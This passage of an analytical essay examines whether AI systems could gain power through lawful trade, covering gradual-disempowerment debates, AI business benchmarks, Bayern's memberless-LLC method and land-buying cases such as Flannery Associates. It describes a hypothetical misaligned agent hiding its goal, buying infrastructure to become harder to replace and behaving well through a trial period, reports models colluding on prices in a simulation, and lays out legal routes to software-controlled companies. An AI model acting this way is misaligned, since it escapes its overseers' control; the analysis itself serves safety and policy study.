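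An AI's share of wealth can keep rising even after its returns fall to the average, because people spend part of their income and the AI can reinvest all of its own. Suppose everyone earns 7% a year, and people spend 3% of their wealth while the AI spends nothing. The AI's holdings then grow by 7% a year and everyone else's by 4%. At those rates, the AI would go from owning a tenth of all wealth to owning half in about 77 years, which is slow enough for governments to respond.

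Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI stands for transformative AI), in which AIs respect human property rights and both sides accumulate capital. The human share of capital still gradually falls toward zero, and AIs capture the benefits of faster growth. This result depends on people running their part of the economy with human labor and AI tools. If people could entrust their savings to AIs as capable as the ones they compete with, it is less clear why their share should vanish.

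### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they couldn't work without human participation, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces people in each of them.

In the economy, companies that keep their workers lose business to companies that replace theirs with AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits then has less reason to care what its citizens want, and AI gives it new ways to influence them. In culture, AIs produce more of what people read and watch, and provide companionship. These three changes reinforce one another. For example, people might want the government to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from automation can spend their money to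 change policy and public opinion.

All of this could happen without a scheming AI. A loyal agent that bought the same farms to make money for its founders would impose the same costs on the neighbors and find the same willing sellers. A hidden goal would affect which deals the agent chose and when it stopped. A misaligned agent might accept a lower profit on a substation than a loyal one would, because owning it made the agent harder to replace, and go on buying long after the founders had as much money as they wanted.

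Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power, isn't convinced by the economic part of this argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he notes that people own the capital today. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to these human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from newly built AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. AIs could also invest people's money for them. Davidson expects a small group of people to end up with most of the wealth. He considers this a serious danger, but thinks everyone would be disempowered only if the AIs were misaligned.

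Kulveit disagrees and thinks the problem remains even if AIs do what their developers want. He notes that property rights and welfare payments depend on the state, so people who live on them need the state to keep working for them. Formal owners can also lose control of what they own. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. One critic objects that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this.

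Davidson's argument is less reassuring for lawful accumulation, since the AI is misaligned by definition. He asks why AIs would come to own capital, but the logistics agent doesn't need to own any. A survey of the world's wealth would count the farms and the data center as the founders' property. An AI's share in the table above is therefore based on what it controls, which a list of the world's richest owners wouldn't show.

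Davidson also thinks that a gradual process gives people time to notice and respond, with AI's help. This is a good reason to expect some correction, especially in the open case, but in the undisclosed case people may not see what they need to respond to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The table makes a similar assumption. In 36 years, an AI's companies could lose money in a financial crisis or a war, or a newer model could replace the AI.

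### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. Power-to is the ability to do many different things, which Turner and colleagues' formula is meant to capture. Power-over is the ability to make others do things they otherwise wouldn't. An AI that gains power over people takes something from them, at least if it has no legitimate claim to that power, but it may gain power-to without taking anything. For example, a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients.

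Bales then describes three ways in which people could lose power:

- Domination means that AIs hold illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops.

Lawful accumulation would lead most directly to disenfranchisement. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AIs control the rest of the galaxy and decide nearly everything about its future. An AI that bought most of the world's land and industry could put people in a similar position on Earth. They would still have their savings and votes, but the AI would decide what most of the economy was used for.

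It is less clear whether such deals lead to domination. Some philosophers hold that people are already dominated if someone else could control them illegitimately, even if that never happens. On this view, a county that depends on an AI for its electricity is dominated before the AI asks for anything. Bales concentrates on cases in which AIs actually use such power, and whether these count as domination depends on what makes power legitimate. A basketball coach tells players what to do, but they agree to it and the coach acts for their benefit. An AI that pays people well to maintain its servers also benefits them, but only because it needs the servers. Bales thinks this would still be domination, though its benefits would have to be weighed against its harms.

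Incapacitation is the least likely of the three to follow from trade alone. An AI with a modest goal can stop buying when it has enough, which leaves plenty for people. But an AI whose goal has no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible forever, always has a reason to buy more. Many AIs with modest goals could together have the same effect, even if each buys little.

Bales concludes that the case for severe disempowerment is simplest if AIs do better by using force than by trading. If they trade, anyone who predicts disempowerment has to explain how economic relationships would cause it. The four mechanisms partly explain this. They show how people could lose influence and become dependent, but an AI would have to accumulate enormous resources before trade left most people unable to live decent lives.

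### Is it a harm at all?

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett defends letting AIs accumulate wealth and influence lawfully. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people live alongside AIs and trade with them while humanity's share of both shrinks, perhaps to a very low level. People could still be better off in absolute terms. If they owned a tenth of the world's wealth but the total was twenty times larger, they would have twice as much as now.

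Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. As a class, aristocrats lost their dominance within a century or two, but many of them invested in industry and lived better than their grandparents had. The new wealth mostly didn't come at their expense. Few people today regret that aristocrats lost control of society, because everyone else gained.

The comparison also suggests that the AIs' own interests may count. Parents let their children become independent and perhaps powerful, and people don't generally think this wrongs the older generation. If an AI has a mind as sophisticated as an adult's, Barnett sees no reason to deny it the same freedom just because it runs on silicon. He asks readers to imagine that parents may rewrite the preferences of their genetically engineered children whenever the children want something other than to serve, even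 if they only want to collect paperclips. Most people would be appalled, but Barnett thinks much alignment research treats AIs this way.

Consent strengthens the case for allowing such deals. A family that sells its farm may want to retire, and a law forbidding the sale would override its wishes for the sake of people who don't own the land. If every seller chose freely, it is hard to say who had the right to stop them. On this view, people who say they have lost control often just dislike other people's decisions.

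This is a serious argument, but the sellers' consent doesn't settle what the residents in the landowner example may reasonably demand, since nobody asked them. Even Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a famous defense of free exchange, argued that if it would be wrong for one person to claim all the drinking water in the world, it would be wrong to buy it all.

The aristocrats did well only where the new order respected their property. In Russia after 1917 it didn't, and many lost everything. Industrialists also competed with them more for workers and status than for food. An AI might want the land itself, and economic growth doesn't create more of it.

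Barnett accepts limits too. He would not call it peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until people died, stole humanity's wealth or subverted the law until people had no rights. He also favors extending freedoms to AIs step by step, since nobody has experience with them. Much of his dispute with his opponents is therefore about what would happen. They mostly agree that having less power would be tolerable if humanity stayed rich and secure, but they doubt that it would.

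### When AIs buy the farmland

A reader asked Barnett about a case in which AIs lawfully buy up agricultural land and use it for something else, so that over months or years large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett answered that mass destitution would be bad, but just as bad if human buyers caused it. He didn't expect it to happen, because he thought automation would make the world so rich that people could easily live on dividends, welfare, charity, help from relatives or jobs in which customers prefer a human.

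Barnett is right that who bought the field makes little difference to a hungry person. Growiec and colleagues similarly observe that inequality within a country is the same whether foreign investors or autonomous AIs receive the gains. But lawful trade has left people without food before. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the main cause was rising prices rather than a lack of food. In his account, wartime spending helped push the price of rice beyond what rural laborers could afford. Other scholars think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few deny that the poor starved while others could still buy rice.

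Whether something similar could happen with AI buyers depends on how much they would pay for the land. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. At typical US rents of around $400 a hectare per year, the land that feeds one person costs about $80 a year. If AIs were willing to pay $50,000 a hectare per year to cover fields with solar panels, that same land would cost $10,000 a year. A shareholder in the companies that build the panels could probably afford that, but someone on a fixed pension might not. With better technology, farmers could grow the same food on less land, which would help both of them.

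So Barnett's answer works if people's incomes rise along with the price of land. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed basic income would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and they favor giving people a share of capital or a payment that rises with capital income. The reader who raised the farmland case wasn't satisfied with welfare, because people who depend on it have little to bargain with. Barnett has answered similar worries by saying that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society, and that the law protects retirees who no longer work. But retirees can vote, and they live among workers who expect to retire and want the same protection.

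A government could deal with the farmland case by reserving enough land for food, or by guaranteeing people an income that keeps up with food prices. AIs could still trade under either measure. But both measures would be much easier to pass before the companies buying the land became the government's main source of revenue.

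## Can AI systems already earn money and hold property?

The logistics agent in the running example earns a profit every year and owns land and buildings through companies. Today's AI systems can do a growing share of the paid work done on a computer, but when researchers have put them in charge of real businesses, most of the businesses have lost money. Owning property may be easier for an AI than earning money. An AI can't own a farm in its own name anywhere in the United States, but a company can, and American law gives a company's founders a lot of freedom to decide who or what runs it.

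### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the work on freelance websites an AI could do. It uses 240 finished projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

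An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The agents' failures included corrupted files, childlike drawings and videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Within eight months the record had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name raised the record to 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

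Better models explain only part of the rise. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave agents more than 30 professional software programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized their drafts. These changes make it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved. They matter less for estimating what an AI could earn, since anyone trying to make money with an agent could set it up the same way.

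The percentages are shares of projects, not of their dollar value. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. They paid less than $300 each on average, compared with $600 across all projects.

An agent also costs money to run. The Center for AI Safety let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose an agent spends the full $150 on every attempt and gets paid only when the client accepts the work. If accepted projects pay $600 on average, it breaks even at a success rate of 25%. At 15.8% it would lose money, and at 41.3% it would earn about $98 per attempt. But if it succeeds mostly on low-paying projects, as Manus did, it would need a success rate of about 52% to break even, so even the best current model would lose money.

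An agent could do better by accepting only the jobs it is good at, but this requires knowing when its work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering the 3D model it was supposed to build. The AI judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. A client who paid for that picture would have good grounds for complaint, so such income wouldn't count as lawful accumulation.

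The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model that can finish two in five freelance projects can therefore still be a poor replacement for an employee.

### Running a business

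A business has to find customers, and AI agents have done worst at this. The Remote Labor Index doesn't test it, because each agent starts with a client who has already decided what to buy.

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose products, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the loss to accumulated mistakes and to discounts that customers could exploit.

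The shop did better in a second phase, with a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional AI roles. These all changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped. A similar vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

AI agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. A model's score is its average over five such years, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version in August 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude,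 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The models in that competition could email one another, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An agreement to fix prices between real companies is a crime in the United States, even though every customer buys willingly. An AI that learns to maximize profit may therefore break the law without stealing from anyone, which would give the authorities a reason to investigate it.

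Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September the shop was still losing money.

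Luna also needed people for more than stocking shelves. In August it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

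A café in Stockholm run by an AI called Mona has had similar trouble. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI costs at least as much as the café brings in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), removed all human help. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a website and the ability to create more agents. The agents couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

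After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. One called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business, which was still worse than leaving its $1,000 unspent.

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours, so this test is weak evidence of what the same agents could do in a year. Andon Market has operated for months, but a gift shop in an expensive city is hard for anyone to run profitably. An AI choosing its own business would probably prefer software or other work that doesn't require rent. The Remote Labor Index also rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so losses in 2026 may not be a good predictor of results in 2028.

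The logistics agent has an easier task than these other agents because its founders gave it a company that already had customers. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in the shop's early weeks that Luna could do each basic task of running a store, but that turning a profit might take something more strategic. A company with loyal customers and a sound business model needs less strategy. The most likely way for an AI to enter business may therefore be to run a company that someone else owns.

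### A company without members

Software is not a legal person, so it can't make a contract or own property for itself. Andon Market's website describes the shop as San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and includes a message signed "Luna, Owner", but Luna couldn't have signed the shop's lease. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed it.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can get nearly the same result through a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a common type of American company whose owners, called members, aren't personally responsible for its debts. Its members write an operating agreement, a private contract that sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

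1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and the machines it runs on to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC can still own a house, sign contracts and go to court. Its operating agreement still requires it to follow the software, and no members remain to change the agreement. The software has no legal rights, but it controls a company that does, and the founders have no right to overrule the software.

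The software doesn't have to be very intelligent, but a court has to be able to establish what it decided. The software also has to respond to lawsuits, because a company that doesn't respond can lose automatically. Bayern suggests the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend the company.

The fourth step looks the most doubtful, since a company might be expected to end when it has no owners, but Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the statutes provide for this situation. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. This is a default rule that the operating agreement can override. New York's law allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

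The third step is harder for today's AI systems than for the simple programs that were common when Bayern first wrote. An agent based on Claude or GPT runs on a model that belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI, so the founder can't transfer the model. The LLC would be a customer of the AI developer, which could change the model or cut off the service. An agent that ran on a model anyone can download, using computers the LLC owned, would avoid this problem. Such models are some months behind the best ones, but that is a small disadvantage if the agent plans to acquire land over decades.

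### Would a court accept it?

Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, has argued that courts would not. One of his arguments is that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern points out that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes LLCs that continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding some.

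Scherer also notes that the model statute divides LLCs into member-managed and manager-managed, which seems to require an LLC to have members or managers. But Bayern observes that the statute defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that isn't manager-managed, so an LLC with neither counts as member-managed. Scherer sees New York's use of "him or her" for managers as another hint, since it suggests they must be human. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies for decades.

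Even if a court decided that the LLC had dissolved, the LLC would still exist until it had paid its debts and sold its property, which can take years. It could still sue during that time, and Bayern argues that software could manage the process.

A less technical objection is that judges would find the result absurd and look for a way to prevent it. Bayern asks how the question would come before a judge. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors learn who controls the buyer. They dislike it, but it is unclear what they could sue for. The seller got the agreed price and could hardly expect to take back the house and keep the money. By then the company may also have tenants, suppliers and employees who would suffer if a court undid its deals.

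Scherer's definitions don't seem to settle the matter. But a judge could accept Bayern's replies to them and still think that New York's "other period" gives a company time to find a new member rather than letting it go without one forever. The house example is also mostly about private lawsuits. Bayern accepts that a state could sue to dissolve such a company, and that a legislature could change the law. He also leaves open how courts would deal with fraud, which normally requires a human who intended to deceive.

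He offers two alternatives in case courts require an LLC to have members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company then has a member, but no human owns either.

The other alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and paid a little to join, and any change to its operating agreement needs 990 votes. If 20 members have agreed in advance to vote against everything, a proposal can get at most 980 votes, so the agreement can never change. Four friends who want the software to stay in charge could get much the same result by requiring a unanimous vote and promising one another not to interfere.

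Bayern also mentions the cruder option of naming a member who doesn't exist. This would require someone to lie, which would make the case falsified rather than just undisclosed. The alternatives that use real companies or real people don't require a lie, at least as long as nobody asks who makes the decisions.

### Identity and mobility

LoPucki agrees with Bayern about what the law allows but is much more alarmed by it, partly because a company gives an algorithm an identity. A family selling a farm would hesitate to sell to an unknown computer program, but people sell land to unfamiliar companies all the time. The company has a name, an address and perhaps a lawyer who attends the closing, and the family could not tell from any of these that software makes the buyer's decisions.

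An algorithm that controls a company can also use the company's rights, which LoPucki says include the rights to own property, hire lawyers, object to unreasonable searches and spend money on political campaigns. Because one company can create others, an AI in charge of one could set up more for its copies. The argument applies beyond LLCs, because LoPucki finds that algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries.

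If one state banned such companies, they could switch to another state's law. American companies can choose which state's law governs them, wherever they do business, and can change that choice later. Other states generally accept the chosen state's rules on who runs the company. States compete to charter companies because companies pay fees and taxes to the state that charters them. Delaware gets more than a fifth of its general revenue this way. LoPucki argues that companies aren't meaningfully regulated when they can choose their own regulator. He concludes that hardly any government could control what algorithms do with companies, especially since governments often can't tell who controls the companies they charter.

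This argument is strong for a business that exists mainly online, but weaker for land and power stations. A company that moves its registration from Ohio to Delaware, which takes a few days, still has its substation in Ohio. Ohio will respect Delaware law on how the company governs itself, but can still decide who may own Ohio farmland or connect to its grid. An AI that wants physical infrastructure therefore has to satisfy the government of every place where it buys.

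### Agents that form companies

In May 2026, an AI agent called Manfred was credited with forming its own company. Services such as Meow also let agents form companies. The task suits an AI because it mostly involves filling in forms and paying fees.

But under American statutes, only a person or another company can be the organizer of an LLC, so an agent that files the paperwork does so on someone's behalf and isn't legally the founder. A company also needs a tax number to hire staff, and the Internal Revenue Service requires any application for one, including for a company set up by Manfred or another agent, to name a human being who controls the company or its money.

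That person may have only lent their name. If so, the form is a problem for everyone involved, because it must state who controls the company, and software does. A company like Bayern's, with no human in charge, might be lawful to create but unable to complete a routine tax form truthfully. The logistics company avoids this problem because its founders own it and could dismiss the agent.

### What a ban would change

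Several US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood. Tennessee has since also passed a ban.

These bans on treating software as a person don't directly forbid Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the LLC. Idaho, like every other state, recognizes LLCs. A court might still cite a ban as evidence that the legislature would disapprove of a company run by software.

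Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including land, financial accounts and intellectual property, and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Any assets associated with an AI would belong to the people or organizations responsible for it. Together these provisions would probably stop an AI from controlling property through a company without members, at least in Ohio.

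They would do much less if a willing human held the title. Suppose a man named Paul owns all the shares of the company that owns the substation, is its only manager, and does whatever an AI advises. The AI holds no office, so the state would have to prove that Paul's decisions aren't really his own. Managers take advice from software every day, and it isn't obvious how much is too much. Bayern similarly says that one cooperating human is enough to give software practical autonomy.

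A ban on companies without members would still make the AI's position riskier, because it would have to trust Paul. If the AI pays him $100,000 a year to hold a substation worth $20 million, he could sell it and keep 200 years' pay. An AI that controlled a company without members could have the company hold the title, or have it sue Paul if he held the substation for the company and sold it. Under a ban, the AI would have nobody to sue through. Bayern notes a similar weakness when the founder stays on as the only member, because by default he can rewrite the operating agreement and take the company's profits.

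The AI could reduce this risk by dividing its property among many people, so that none of them could take much, or by paying them enough that they preferred to keep the job. Both would cost money and create more witnesses. A ban would therefore act somewhat like a tax on accumulation and give people like Paul a way to stop the accumulation. But the ban would also weaken the incentive that Salib and Goldstein rely on, because an AI that can't securely own anything has less to lose by breaking the law.

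A ban would change almost nothing for the logistics agent, because the company's founders own it. If Ohio passed its bill, they might have to take away the agent's job title and approve its purchases themselves. That would take them a few minutes a month, and they have no reason to refuse.

### Delaware's proposal

Delaware is considering the opposite approach, a new type of company for AI agents. In July 2026 its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, proposed the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. An agent would manage the company's daily business, and the company could own property, take on debts and go to court. At the time, the state was still inviting companies to help develop the rules.

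An AIC would have one member, who would have to provide it with enough capital. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to provide that capital, or after using the company for fraud or a deliberate violation of the law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test, when the test ends and how to complain.

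A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs couldn't engage in banking, and the program would end after 30 months.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will do business whether or not it is legal, and that a ban would push them offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Norm Ai has an interest in this argument because it leads the partnership developing the rules, but *How to Count AIs* makes a similar case for bringing AI-run companies into the open. Such rules would give honest developers a lawful option that today's statutes don't clearly provide. If most AI-run companies registered, an unregistered one might look more suspicious.

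The proposal would create an open case with an unusually good record of what the AI did, but it would help less against an AI with a hidden goal. Such an AI could stay out of the program and use an ordinary LLC, or it could join and behave perfectly for 30 months, which is less than a third of the time the logistics agent spends buying land. Its good behavior might then help persuade legislators to make the program permanent.

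The rule on members also leaves a gap. The single member can be "a person or an entity", so a company could be responsible for an AIC, and under Bayern's reading of the law that company might have no people in it. The committee could prevent this by admitting only AICs whose member is an identifiable human or is controlled by one. To do so reliably, it would have to find out who actually controls a company, not just who is named in its documents.

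## What happened when people bought land in secret through lawful deals?

Officials and journalists have long had to find out who is behind the names on company documents. Some of the human buyers they looked for had assembled large areas of land in secret, paying the sellers well and breaking no obvious law. In three such cases, in California, Florida and Arizona, someone eventually identified the buyer, but usually after the most important deals.

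### Flannery Associates

In 2018 a Delaware company called Flannery Associates began buying rangeland in Solano County, northeast of San Francisco. By May 2023 it had bought or agreed to buy about 140 properties for more than $800 million, according to its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2023) against some local landowners. The area has wind farms, transmission lines and substations, so the logistics agent in the running example might have chosen it too.

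Flannery paid far more than anyone else was offering. In 2019 a director of a local bank sold Flannery about 2,500 acres for $20.9 million, about $8,400 an acre. The company later offered more than $15,000 an acre to owners who had recently told tax authorities that their land was worth between $1,100 and $4,000 an acre. Owners could also keep their income from wind turbines and use the land rent-free for decades. The company gave these figures in a lawsuit in which it wanted to look generous, but The Real Deal (2023) also reported that it paid premium prices. Lawyers for some of the sellers said that their clients had no idea what the land was for.

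The purchases were fairly easy to notice. Flannery's name was on the deeds, and in July 2022 one landowner emailed another a map of everything Flannery owned. Catherine Moy, the mayor of nearby Fairfield, was among the first to draw attention to the buying, according to KDRT's *Davisville, Sept. 4, 2023* (2023). But the deeds didn't show who owned Flannery. It was a Delaware company, and Delaware doesn't require companies to disclose their owners or officers, as Christopher Cabaldon, a former mayor of West Sacramento, complained in *California needs to step up after shadowy land deals* (2023).

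The Blaze reports that Flannery's lawyer told the county the owners were "a group of families looking to diversify their portfolio", including into farmland. The lawyer did not name the families or hint at their plans. This barely qualifies as the human equivalent of the undisclosed case.

People worried more about the land's location than about the secrecy. Flannery's land came to surround much of Travis Air Force Base, a major military transport hub, and the local congressman, John Garamendi, suspected that the buyers were Chinese, according to California Local. The company's lawyers said that 97% of its money was American and the rest British and Irish. By July 2023, an Air Force office that looks into foreign investment had been investigating the purchases for about eight months. In August, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews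 foreign deals for security risks, was examining them too, according to Task & Purpose. An all-American buyer that was just as secretive but bought land far from any base might not have attracted a federal inquiry.

On August 25, 2023, the *New York Times* identified Jan Sramek, a former Goldman Sachs trader, as the man behind the purchases. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that his backers included the investor Michael Moritz and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. They wanted to build a city. The group was already preparing to announce the plan, and residents had received a poll about it.

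The company told another congressman, Mike Thompson, that secrecy had been critical to the purchases, ABC7 News reports. Secrecy made commercial sense because an owner who knows that a rich buyer needs every parcel can hold out for much more than the land is worth to anyone else. The group kept the secret for five years, about as long as it needed to. By November 2023 it had all the land it needed, according to Lopez and Merrill (2023), in *Silicon Valley billionaires are done buying land for their planned tech utopia*.

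### The owners who held out

Some owners held out anyway. In May 2023 Flannery sued a group of them, accusing them of fixing prices, and demanded at least $510 million, three times what it said the alleged price-fixing had cost it so far. Its evidence included a text message in which one owner wrote that the remaining owners should agree on what they would want for their properties.

The owners asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that their refusal to sell had kept Flannery from gaining a monopoly over the county's land. In March 2024 the judge rejected this argument in *Flannery Associates LLC v. Barnes Family Ranch Associates, LLC* (2024), holding that the claim depended on the sellers' conduct, whether or not the buyer had a monopoly on the land. Any owner could refuse to sell, but the owners could not lawfully fix the price together.

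At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The case never reached trial. More than half of the defendants had settled by the time of the ruling. Most of the others had settled by September 2024, according to KQED's *Farmers Who Refused to Sell Land to California Forever Settle Suits*. The last two had settled by January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *California Forever developer settles price-fixing lawsuit with final defendants* (2026).

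The ruling hurts the county of 1,000 landowners in the earlier example. The buyer could sue the owners if they jointly demanded a very high price to protect their neighbors, but it could buy from one owner after another until it held most of the county. Its growing share of the land would not in itself be an offense.

The lawsuit also makes it less clear that all the deals were voluntary. Garamendi told KQED that Flannery had used strong-arm techniques to force people to sell. Going to court is lawful, but a family that sells because it can't afford to keep fighting a $510 million claim isn't selling entirely by choice. An AI with more money than its neighbors could lawfully put the same pressure on them.

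### Owning the land but not building on it

The group kept all of its land after being discovered. Flannery's parent company, California Forever, has spent $1 billion on nearly 70,000 acres, more than a tenth of the county, according to Yu and Wolffe (2026), in *Inside California Forever’s High-Pressure Push to Fast-Track a Shipyard*. But it still hasn't built a city there. A 1984 local measure requires voters to approve any rezoning, and the company has not yet won their approval.

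California Forever sought voter approval for its planned city through a 2024 ballot measure, then withdrew the measure in July. The Vallejo Sun reports that a preliminary review had projected the city would cost the county and other local agencies nearly $200 million a year more than it brought in, and that polls showed substantial opposition.

California Forever then looked for ways around the county's voters. Suisun City, a small nearby city, is considering annexing 22,873 acres, according to the City of Suisun City's *Notice of Availability and Intent to Prepare an Environmental Impact Report* (2025). Annexation would free the land from the county's building limits. The company is reimbursing the city for the staff and consultants working on the annexation, and in September 2026 it bought a row of vacant properties on the city's Main Street, according to Jones (2026), in *Suisun City closes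 deal to sell Main Street properties to California Forever*. A county commission will make the final decision, which city officials expect in 2027 or 2028, the Vallejo Sun reports.

The company also lobbied the state for a shipyard on the county's waterfront and hired two former leaders of the California Senate to help (Wolffe and Yu, 2026, *Tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers in renewed push*). In September 2025 the county supervisors endorsed a shipyard bill they had received only hours earlier, because they feared the state would otherwise act without them. A new version of the bill the next summer would have exempted 1,350 acres from California's environmental review law. On August 25, 2026, the supervisors opposed it by three votes to two, which killed it for the year (Wolffe and Yu, 2026, *Surprise Solano County vote kills California Forever’s shipyard bill for this year*).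 The shipbuilder the backers had hoped to attract had already chosen Texas. Governor Gavin Newsom, who supported the bill, said county leaders would "inevitably" accept the development.

He may be right, since the company can wait and try again. But after spending eight years and $1 billion, it still doesn't have permission to build. An AI that needed a new city, or a large data center on farmland, would face the same obstacle. If it only wanted to hold farmland and collect rent from wind farms, it wouldn't need voters' approval.

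### Disney in Florida

Other people's motels and shops had sprung up around Disneyland in California, so Walt Disney wanted enough land to control the surroundings of his next park. From 1964 his agents secretly bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando, Florida, for about $5 million, or roughly $180 an acre. They bought through several companies, including Tomahawk Properties, the Latin-American Development and Management Corporation and Ayefour, named after the nearby highway I-4, and a Disney lawyer, Robert Price Foster, introduced himself as Bob Price.

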